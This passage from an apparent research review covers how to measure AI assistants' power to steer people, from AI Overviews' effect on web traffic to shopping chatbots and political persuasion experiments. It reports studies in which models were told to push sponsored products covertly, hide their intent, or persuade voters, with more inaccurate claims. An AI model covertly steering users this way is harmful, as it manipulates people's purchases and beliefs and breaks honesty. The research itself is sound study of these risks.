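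This design, known as difference-in-differences, can show that the overviews caused a change in traffic only if traffic to the different language versions would have moved in parallel without them. The researchers found no significant divergence before the release. Their conclusion holds if the divergence after the release was at most 40% of the largest one before it when German is the comparison, or 35% when French is, which are fairly modest margins. With Japanese as the comparison, over a shorter period, the decline was 16.53%, which they treat as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

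### Hiding the answer at random

Agarwal and Sen ran a randomized experiment for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and had them install a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension removed any AI Overview before it appeared and moved the links up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. Each person stayed in the same group throughout, so habits formed on one search could carry over to the next without mixing the two conditions.

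On searches where Google would have shown an overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid it and 0.38 when it did not. Overviews therefore reduced these clicks by 38% (39.8% in a later summary by Agarwal and Sen). The share of searches with no such click was 54% with the overview hidden and 72% with it shown. On searches for which Google had no overview to show, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if hiding the overviews caused the difference. Hiding an overview had an effect only when it was at the very top of the page.

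The experiment's 38% drop in clicks is compatible with the 5% drop in Wikipedia's traffic. The 38% applies only to searches that show overviews, which were about 42% of the searches in the experiment. Across all searches, clicks per search fell from 0.64 to 0.52, or 19%. Only about 40% of the traffic to English Wikipedia comes from the United States, and the Wikipedia data end in December 2024, when Google showed overviews less often. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that the experiment's volunteers were relatively active users and that Wikipedia may differ from other publishers.

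Removing the overview is one action that Google could take, so its effect gives a lower bound on Google's performative power over publishers' traffic. The bound is 0.12 outside clicks per search across all the participants' searches, or 0.23 on the searches that would have had an overview. The extension also recorded which websites people went on to visit, but the experiment did not measure what an overview led them to believe or decide about the subject of their search. Participants in both groups were equally satisfied with their searches and found information equally easily.

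### What has to change for an assistant

An assistant's answer has no list of links to reorder, so swapping links can't measure how it steers people. It can do so through the sources it draws on, what it leaves out and how it words the rest. AI Overviews already raise this problem. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that overviews cite do not appear on the first page of results for the same query. They also found no support in the cited pages for 11% of the claims they checked, although that share might fall to about 5% if the videos and social media posts they could not read supported the claims.

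Studies disagree on whether AI search makes sources more or less credible. Aral and colleagues found that AI search cites less credible sources than traditional search. Xu and colleagues found that sources in AI overviews were more credible than the first page of search results as a whole, but slightly less credible than its top three links.

An extension could still delete a product or a sentence from an assistant's answer. To reword the answer, the researchers would need their own language model, so the experiment would partly measure that model. They would also have to hold the text back until the new version was ready, which could take much longer than 40 milliseconds.

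Two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Researchers therefore have to test a rule, such as never mentioning a certain brand, and average its effect over all the answers people receive under it, rather than compare one answer with another.

Searches are hard to count when they happen in a conversation. In the same experiment, Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface, for every search. Follow-up messages could be new questions, refinements or just thanks, so they counted a whole conversation as one search. People in this group clicked through to 0.36 websites per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group. But far more of them dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the change. Those who stayed probably minded the change least, so Agarwal and Sen treat the comparison as exploratory.

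The first answer in a conversation shapes the questions that follow, and an assistant that remembers earlier chats can carry the effect into the next one. Researchers testing an assistant would therefore have to randomize people, as Agarwal and Sen did, instead of individual searches. Such a trial needs far more participants than Powermeter had. In their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) estimated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks. Detecting a one-point change takes roughly 25 times as many, or more than 3,000 per group, and many of an assistant's effects on people's decisions could be that small.

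Browser extensions also don't work inside phone apps. Agarwal and Sen admitted only people who used Chrome as their sole browser on a desktop computer, and the extension did not record what participants did on their phones.

Consent is harder still. Participants in both experiments agreed to install the extension, and Powermeter's volunteers knew the purpose of the study. Agarwal and Sen did not tell people which change they would see, and over 95% of those in the control group and the group without overviews either noticed no change or weren't sure. This helps the experiment, because people who know what has changed may behave differently. Hiding a summary does little harm, but an altered answer about a drug dose or a voting deadline could hurt someone who doesn't know about the change. Researchers can ask people to agree in advance to a range of changes, keep every statement true, leave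 out medical and election questions and explain everything afterwards. These precautions remove some of the most powerful actions from the test, so an ethical experiment will probably understate what an operator or an intruder could do.

### Choosing a design

An extension is the best option for an outsider who wants to study people's own questions in a service that runs in a browser. But it breaks easily, because Google frequently changes the code of its results pages. It also leaves researchers partly dependent on Google, because they distributed both extensions through Google's Chrome store, and Agarwal and Sen's had to pass Google's review.

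In a simulated service, researchers build their own chat window on top of a commercial model and write its instructions. They can test blatant changes, and participants can agree to them beforehand. Salvi and colleagues did this with their book chatbot. But participants cannot switch to a rival service, so the result may overstate the effect in a live service.

Unlike outsiders, the operator can run an A/B test that shows different versions to random groups of its real users, on phones as well as computers, and can follow them for months. Hardt and colleagues point out that firms can use such tests to choose a model based on how people respond to it in use, so a firm that does this may already know a good deal about how much it can steer people. But the firm decides what to test and what to publish. Google has claimed that overviews send websites higher-quality visits, but Agarwal and Sen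 found no difference in how long visitors stayed or how often they left immediately.

A staggered release covers the whole population and does not require anyone to install anything. But as the Wikipedia study shows, it measures only the change the firm chose to make, and the estimate depends on finding a comparable group that did not get the change. A developer could create comparable groups by randomizing the order of release. Where the law gives researchers access to a platform's data, they can study what people saw and did, but the data show only correlations unless they include the firm's own randomized tests.

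For an assistant that people use mainly through an app, only the operator can run a full live experiment. An auditor who needs to measure the size of an effect should agree with the firm on the list of changes before the test starts, and should receive the records of who saw which version, including for tests that found no effect. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the auditor can use a simulated service to find which changes are worrying. The auditor can then use a browser extension to test the mildest of those changes on people who use the assistant in a browser.

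## Measuring the effect on what people buy

Researchers began measuring an assistant's effect on purchases in simulated shops. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had participants choose between two products with help from a shopping assistant running on GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time. The assistant asked about their preferences and then subtly pushed one product. The researchers told it not to lie and varied which product it pushed.

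About 39% of participants did not notice the assistant's push. Of these, 76% chose product A when the assistant favoured A and 31% when it favoured B. Among those who noticed, the figures were 67% and 37%. People who noticed may have differed in other ways, so the smaller effect on them doesn't prove that noticing protected them. Overall, reversing the push changed the choices of about 36% of participants.

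The experiment compared two opposite pushes, with no neutral assistant. Under Hardt and colleagues' definition, the results of two such pushes can differ by up to twice the performative power. If a neutral assistant is the reference state, the lower bound on performative power is therefore 18 points, not 36. The purchase was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly.

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues came closer to real shopping, since participants chose from 5,495 titles and expected to receive a book. In January 2026 the researchers tested the search page, the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one. Two weeks later they recruited new participants to test two other persuasive chatbots. One warned people that it would promote some books and labelled those "Sponsored". The other had instructions to hide what it was doing. About 400 people used each version.

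| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping their book once told of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
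| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. A participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The warning and labels lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was sized to detect a difference of about 10 points, so labels may still help a little, but they clearly did not undo the persuasion.

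### A chatbot in a working shop

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomized experiments that a large online retailer ran on its customers between September 2023 and June 2024. In one of them, 44,614 people contacted the retailer with a question before buying. Two-thirds got an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available. Sales were 16.3% higher in the chatbot group. Only about 7% of the people in the experiment bought anything, so the gain was small in absolute terms.

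The retailer also used AI to interpret search queries and write product descriptions, which raised sales by 2–3%. AI-written push messages and advertising titles had no detectable effect. The increases came mainly from more people buying something. The average order hardly changed, and neither returns nor customer ratings got worse.

The chatbot experiment compares customers who had the chatbot with customers who had no help, so it measures the effect of having the chatbot at all, not how far the retailer could push people towards a particular product. The retailer did not release the conversations, and Fang and colleagues cannot separate useful information from persuasion. If having the chatbot is now the baseline, switching it off would cut sales to these customers by about 14% (0.163/1.163), which is a lower bound on the retailer's power over their spending in its shop. Some of that spending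 might have moved to or from other shops. Two of the five researchers were consultants for the retailer and another was its employee.

### From a recommendation to the open web

Someone may ask ChatGPT about running watches, then two days later search for one of the brands it named and buy a watch from an ordinary shop. The shop's records will credit the sale to the search engine. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tried to link such purchases to the earlier AI conversations. They work at Scrunch AI, a company that tracks how people encounter brands in AI conversations, and they used its panel of volunteers who share both their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

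For each brand an assistant mentioned, they checked whether the user did any of three things in the next seven days: search Google for the brand, visit its website, or open a retailer's page for one of its products. They then subtracted how often the same user had done so in earlier weeks:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,r,b)\in E}\left[Y_{irb}(T_r,\,T_r+7) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k\in\{14,21,28\}} Y_{irb}(T_r-k,\,T_r-k+7)\right]$$

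$E$ is the set of mentions under study, each a combination of a user $i$, a response $r$ and a brand $b$. $T_r$ is the time of the response in days. $Y$ is 1 if the user took the action being measured during the window in brackets and 0 otherwise. The second term is the baseline, an average over three week-long windows that began 14, 21 and 28 days before the response.

The formula gives a misleading answer when applied to every mention, because visits to a brand's website were already 1.68 percentage points above the baseline in the three days before the assistant mentioned it. Many mentions concerned things people already used, such as a Netflix download, and those people would have visited Netflix anyway. Iannelli and Ai therefore kept only cases where the assistant recommended a brand that the user had no recorded contact with in the previous week. In these cases, searches for the brand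 rose from 2.9% to 7.2%, visits to its website from 3.1% to 5.5%, and visits to a retailer's page for it from 0.8% to 1.8%. Passing mentions raised the same three figures by only 1.8, 1.1 and 0.3 percentage points.

Their best evidence for causation comes from brands the assistant could have named but didn't. If people were simply in the mood to buy a watch, searches for the unnamed watch brands should have risen too, but they rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 for the recommended brand in the same responses. The effect also held for people who had shown no recent interest in competing brands, and for brands the user had not named first. The gap was narrower for retailer pages (0.8 against 0.3 points), and the margins of error overlapped.

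One of the checks required 28 days without contact instead of seven, and the estimated effects grew. Because all three baseline windows fall inside those 28 days, the baseline is zero by construction and the larger figures add no support.

A more serious problem is that a user may have another reason to buy one particular brand. Suppose a friend praises a Garmin watch, and the user then asks ChatGPT about running watches, gets Garmin as the recommendation, and searches for it. The friend's praise may have caused the search, and none of the controls would reveal it. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that only a randomized design could rule this out. They also did not observe purchases, and they do not disclose how many people are on the panel. The rise in searches is probably at least partly real, but the figures are not a lower bound in the way that a randomized result is.

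### How a conversation steers a purchase

Naming a brand seems to matter more than where it comes in the answer. Iannelli and Ai found that searches rose by about the same amount whether a brand was mentioned first, second or third. Their figure includes passing mentions, so it does not isolate the effect of recommendations. In the book experiment, putting sponsored books first without promoting them had little effect. On Google's results page, by contrast, moving the top link down one place reduced its clicks by 44%. This may be because people read all of a short answer but only the top of a long page.

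What an assistant says about the alternatives may matter more than what it says about the product it favours. In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, but they also warned readers about the others or described them flatly. Salvi and colleagues estimated how strongly each tactic was associated with choosing a sponsored book. Warnings about the alternatives had the strongest association (20.9 points), followed by flat descriptions of them (18.9) and tailoring the pitch to the reader (11.8). These are only associations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and readers who were easy to persuade may have drawn out more of them. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, and an advertiser who matched books to readers could probably do better.

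An assistant can also steer with its questions. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models an assistant that earns more from some items than others and narrows the choice by asking the user to pick between groups of items. The user doesn't know the individual items yet, so she picks the group whose average quality seems better, and this repeats until one item is left.

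Suppose a user is choosing among four restaurants, which she would value at 10, 6, 1 and 1 if she knew them, and the one worth 6 pays the assistant. The assistant asks whether she would like that restaurant or something else. The other three average 4, so she takes it and never learns about the one worth 10. If the assistant had offered the one worth 10 first, she would have taken it. Banchio and colleagues prove that she can only end up with an item worth at least the overall average, here 4.5, so no question could have led her to a restaurant worth 1.

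In practice the assistant doesn't know her tastes, and a fixed order of offers can work very badly for it. Banchio, in an article for Bocconi University, compares the fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. A suitably random order guarantees the assistant at least 1/(n−1) of what it could earn if it knew her tastes, where n is the number of items, so a third with four restaurants. An assistant using a random order would not ask everyone the same thing, so an auditor would need many conversations to detect the pattern. The model assumes that people judge a group by its average and never go back, and the paper presents it as a theoretical exercise. Neither the two-product experiment nor the book experiment varied the questions separately from the persuasion.

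*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 825,000 real exchanges with ChatGPT that 300 people had downloaded under EU data protection law and donated. The study counted ChatGPT as trying to steer whenever it ended a response with a follow-up question or a request for more information. ChatGPT did so in about 43% of exchanges, and people went along in somewhat under half of those. The share of conversations in which someone followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards.

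People can follow an assistant's suggestion without buying anything different. Someone who answers "What's your budget?" counts as steered, even if she then buys the watch she would have bought anyway. GPT-4o did the labelling, and its labels matched the researchers' own judgement in 75% of the cases they checked. People followed suggestions least often in conversations where they used ChatGPT as an adviser (25.3%, against 42.3% where they treated it as a companion), and choosing a product is closer to seeking advice. An experiment could test whether follow-up questions change what people buy by switching them off for a random group of users and comparing that group's purchases with other users'.

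### Advertising inside assistants

Companies can now pay to appear next to an assistant's answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that in October 2026, eight months after the advertisements launched, ChatGPT had them in 89 countries and had attracted more than 100,000 advertisers to date. About 60,000 were active early that month, according to an estimate cited in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. Only users of the Free and Go plans see the advertisements. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers in September.

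OpenAI says its advertisements are separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. But AdExchanger reports that within months the format changed from a shaded box with a conspicuous "sponsored" label to an unboxed advertisement with a small label off to the side. In an April 2025 survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% rated advertisements in AI responses unacceptable and 4.2% rated them acceptable.

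Other companies have different advertising policies. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares official policies as of May 2026. Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answer, with a sentence linking them to the conversation. Google can show ads above or below its AI Overviews and, in some countries, inside them. Perplexity says advertisers cannot pay to appear among its product listings, and Anthropic promises no advertising in Claude.

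Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence by how deeply it enters the answer:

- **Product mentions.** The answer names a particular product because someone paid for it.
- **Framing.** The answer favours a whole category, for example by suggesting vitamin deficiency to someone who complains of tiredness, to the benefit of supplement makers.
- **Redirection.** The assistant steers the next step, such as which website to open or, when it books a trip itself, which travel service to use.
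- **Preference shaping.** Repeated conversations gradually change what the user wants.

They define influence as the difference between the probability that a product is recommended or chosen with the intervention and the probability without any intervention. This is close to performative power, but the baseline is an assistant free of commercial interference, so the measure would also include any commercial bias already in today's answers.

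Deployed advertising is mostly of the first kind, which is also the easiest to test. A browser extension could hide labelled advertisements for a random group of users, as Agarwal and Sen did with AI Overviews. This method can't measure the effect of framing, because there is no advertisement to hide. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the warnings about unsponsored books, which are a kind of framing, were associated with larger shifts in choice than the praise was. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence of preference shaping in commercial services. Brands can also rewrite their own web pages so that assistants recommend them, without paying the assistant's operator.

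### Which outcome to record

Clicks are the easiest outcome to record but the least suitable for measuring an assistant's effect. Iannelli and Ai found that links inside the answers accounted for only a tiny share of later visits to brands, because people mostly searched for the brand's name. Counting visits to a brand's own website can also mislead. In a separate test on beauty brands, mentions had no clear effect on visits to the brands' own sites but raised visits to retailers' pages by 2.9 points.

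A choice is a better measure, and a choice with something at stake is better still. In the book experiment, only about a third of participants preferred their book to a dollar. If they kept sponsored books about as often as the others, the persuasive chatbot's effect shrinks from 34.4 points for choosing a sponsored book to about 12 for choosing and keeping one. People kept about as many books overall with the persuasive chatbot as without it, so a publisher that paid for promotion would have gained a lot, while the bookseller would have gained nothing measurable. The retailer's chatbot, by contrast, increased total sales, but there is no evidence on which products gained.

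An assistant that changes a larger share of its users' choices can have a smaller effect on what they spend. Suppose one assistant moves 10% of its users to a washing machine that costs 20 euros more, and another moves 2% to one that costs 300 euros more. The first has five times the effect on choices, but it costs its users an average of 2 euros each, while the second costs them 6.

Ranking by regret gives yet another order. The book chatbot that hid its intent shifted choices much less than the openly persuasive one, but about the same share of each group gave up their book after learning about the sponsorship. Some may have done so out of annoyance at the researchers' explanation, which told them they had been in an experiment on manipulation. Returns and repeat purchases some weeks later would measure regret better, and retailers already have those records.

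The measured effect also depends on which users are studied. Searches for a brand rose by 6.6 points after a recommendation from ChatGPT, compared with 1.5 after one from Gemini. Among people who used both, Iannelli and Ai found no significant difference, although the margin of error was wide. ChatGPT's users seem to be more active on the web. A comparison of how persuasive the two models are should use people who use both, while a measure of each firm's performative power should use that firm's own users.

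An auditor who has the firm's cooperation should record what each person buys and how much they paid, entering "nothing" for anyone who doesn't buy. Returns should go in a separate column.

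## Measuring the effect on beliefs and votes

Nobody keeps a record of what people believe, and ballots are secret, so researchers who want to know whether an assistant changes political views have to ask people. In the standard experiment, participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each participant to discuss the statement with a chatbot or to a control condition, often a chat about something unrelated. Everyone rates the statement again, and some researchers ask a third time weeks or months later.

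A typical analysis fits an equation of this form:

$$y_i^{\text{after}} = \alpha + \tau T_i + \beta\, y_i^{\text{before}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is participant $i$'s rating before or after the conversation, and $T_i$ is 1 if she had the political conversation and 0 if she was in the control group. The analysis estimates $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the persuasive effect $\tau$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Suppose average ratings start at 40 in both groups, then rise to 52 after the political conversation and to 42 in the control group. The effect is 10 points, because ratings would apparently have risen by two points without persuasion. Including the earlier rating makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in later ratings comes from differences in people's starting ratings.

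With an average effect of 10 points, everyone may have moved 10 points or a fifth of people may have moved 50, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. The effect is also measured against having no political conversation, whereas performative power is measured against the current assistant. If the current assistant already moves people three points towards the same position, a version told to persuade moves them only seven points further, but if it moves them three points the other way, the gap is 13 points.

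### Models that researchers told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the largest study of this kind, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it. They had to stay for only two exchanges to get paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

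Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, compared with a total effect of 10.6 points for the leading models of the time. Post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text, could make a bigger difference. Two releases of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade a person most, and sent that reply at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open models. It also made a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A developer can therefore change how persuasive its assistant is with an ordinary update, so an estimate of steering capacity may be out of date within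 months.

Models told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5.

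More persuasive AI tended to be less accurate. An AI system with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. From all their results, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, against 16%. The false claims look more like a by-product of the persuasion than its cause, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

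Instructing a model to supply facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information instruction in an experiment with 12,988 people and four models from 2025. It made Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A developer who tests a new model with last year's most persuasive instructions could therefore underestimate how persuasive it is. None of the models refused to persuade.

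Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Conversations raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. These are changes in the share of supporters, so they can't be compared directly with the shifts on the 0–100 scale in the *Science* study. The comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between the two formats, but it doesn't show which persuades more per minute, because the video was short and the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

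It is less clear how much the conversation itself adds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that reading AI-written messages changed attitudes, even on polarized topics such as an assault weapons ban. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The *Science* study found that a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. It is the better guide on conversation because it is much larger. On tailoring, the *Science* study and Argyle, Busby and colleagues had roughly similar results, with tailoring adding little.

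### How models compare with skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong reasons to win. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations, and participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. There were also canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

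| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their gain was small enough to be chance. No individual persuader did better than the AI once the researchers allowed for luck. Among people who opposed a position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

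The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the researchers assigned the limits at random, this is stronger evidence than the link between claims and persuasion in the *Science* study. But the limits changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information, as their sense that the partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

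In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence. The canvassers worked by text message, and some of their skill may depend on meeting people at the door. The stakes were also low. Still, the AI's lead extended to an action that cost people money.

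A campaign can compare AI with skilled people to learn whether it should replace its canvassers, and a regulator can use the same comparison to learn how much worse AI could make existing practice. The comparison isn't directly relevant to performative power, which is defined without reference to what a person could do.

### Candidates and ballot measures

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move than opinions about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that Trump supporters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In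 Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that support for a ballot measure rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics when the chatbot argued for it. Voters probably had less settled views about the measure than about Trump and Harris.

All of these figures depend on who the chatbot was arguing with. The 3.9 points apply to likely Trump voters, and an assistant that favoured Harris would also be talking to people who already supported her. In the *Science* study, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could weaken people's views but not strengthen them. If a chatbot moves opponents by 15 points and leaves everyone else where they were, its average effect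 on an evenly divided public is 7.5 points.

### Models with a built-in slant

A firm can give its assistant a political lean and leave it to answer questions, without telling it to win arguments. Concern about this predates ChatGPT. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, ran three experiments with 1,736 Americans to test whether a single answer, shown in a box above search results or spoken by a voice assistant, could change voting preferences. The election was for prime minister of Australia, so participants had not already made up their minds. That suits a study of how much influence is possible, but the results reveal little about voters who have known both candidates for years.

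Researchers have since tested slanted chatbots, mostly on small groups. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes a University of Washington study in which 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats used biased versions of ChatGPT. The chatbots swayed participants' opinions, though knowing more about AI may have protected them somewhat. One test used obscure issues, such as covenant marriage, on which few people have firm views.

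*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had 83 people discuss a topic with a chatbot that took both sides, always disagreed with them or always agreed. Afterwards, 59% of those with the disagreeing chatbot had changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those with the balanced one. The 31% doesn't measure the effect of the balanced chatbot, because some people would have changed their answer anyway and the study had no group without a chatbot. Constant disagreement raised the share by 28 points relative to the balanced chatbot, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

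Small studies can also lose the benefit of random assignment by excluding participants who leave early. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) examined whether chatbots that framed public spending in terms of particular values changed people's opinions about it. The analysis included only participants who completed at least six interactions. If a slanted chatbot annoys people who disagree with it and they leave early, those who remain will be easier to persuade, and the slant will look more effective than it is. Comparing everyone assigned to each version, including those who left, avoids this bias.

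### Models that only answer questions

Most people who consult an assistant about politics want information, and nobody has instructed the model to persuade them. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment close to this situation, in which people read summaries that popular chatbots produced in response to simple questions about historical events. The summaries influenced their social and political opinions. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, calls the shifts subtle and notes that they occurred even when the information was accurate.

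An accurate summary can still favor one side, for example by describing the strikers' grievances at length and the employers' in a sentence. Such a summary would score as fully accurate under the fact-checking in the *Science* study. To detect this kind of influence, an auditor has to compare two accurate answers to the same question and measure what people think after reading each.

The UK trials of political research with chatbots also studied ordinary use, and instructing the chatbots to flatter or persuade made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the large effect of persuasive instructions in the *Science* study, unless people looking up facts can ignore attempts to persuade them. Participants in the persuasion experiments had no purpose of their own and could only respond to the model's argument.

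The format of an answer can also influence people. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which people who searched with a language model asked for and read a narrower range of views than people who used ordinary search. In these experiments, an opinionated tone also tended to reinforce what people already thought. In another experiment, adding links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education. A firm could thus make its answers more influential by adding references, without changing the text.

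There is much less evidence about the effect of ordinary answers than about deliberate persuasion. All the double-digit effects come from studies where the model was told to persuade or where people had little prior opinion. They show how persuasive a firm or an intruder could make a model, but they don't measure how much ChatGPT moved voters this autumn.

### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 people rate the same positions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the conversations about the charity, people who had talked to an AI were no more likely to give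 generously than people who had talked to a canvasser, and neither group differed detectably from the control group.

The follow-up was not part of the researchers' registered plan, but 1.9 points of the difference still remained months later. That would be less likely if participants had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

Which figure matters depends on the date of the vote. The effect of a conversation the evening before an election has little time to fade, so the immediate figure is the relevant one. For opinions that build up over a year, the later figure is a better guide, at least for someone who has only one conversation.

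### Why real effects may be smaller or larger

Participants in these experiments are paid to talk about politics, and few people would choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a chatbot. Those in the *Science* study stayed longer than they had to, which suggests some interest, but they had already agreed to take a survey. They also heard only one side, whereas in a campaign the rival party responds, friends disagree and the news changes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that messages tend to vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a very persuasive chatbot that few people use for politics may have less effect overall than a less persuasive one that millions consult.

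Nature Asia (2025) gives another reason for caution about the voter study: participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect may differ in real political settings. It could well be larger there, because people seem to resist when they know a chatbot is trying to sway them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions if they had reason to think it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief general warning before the conversation gave some protection. Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't appear to do the same, according to research that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite. The warning in the book experiment also did little. Warnings may work better for politics,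 where people expect to be on opposite sides, than for novels.

An assistant that someone has used every day for a year may influence her more than one she first uses in a survey. She may trust it because it has been right about her tax return and her boiler, and it may remember her worries about her job or her children. The *Science* study's small gain from personal information came from a few demographic facts and a short statement of the person's views, so it is weak evidence about an assistant with a year of conversations to draw on.

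The largest unknown is the effect of repeated conversations. If each one left a shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, 40 conversations would move someone by 76 points, which is not believable. People must eventually become harder to move, but nobody has measured when. The experiments also can't show whether repetition makes the effect fade more slowly or whether people tire of the argument.

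The operator of a live assistant could find out with an A/B test that runs for several months, surveying users before and after. It would need a lot of people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

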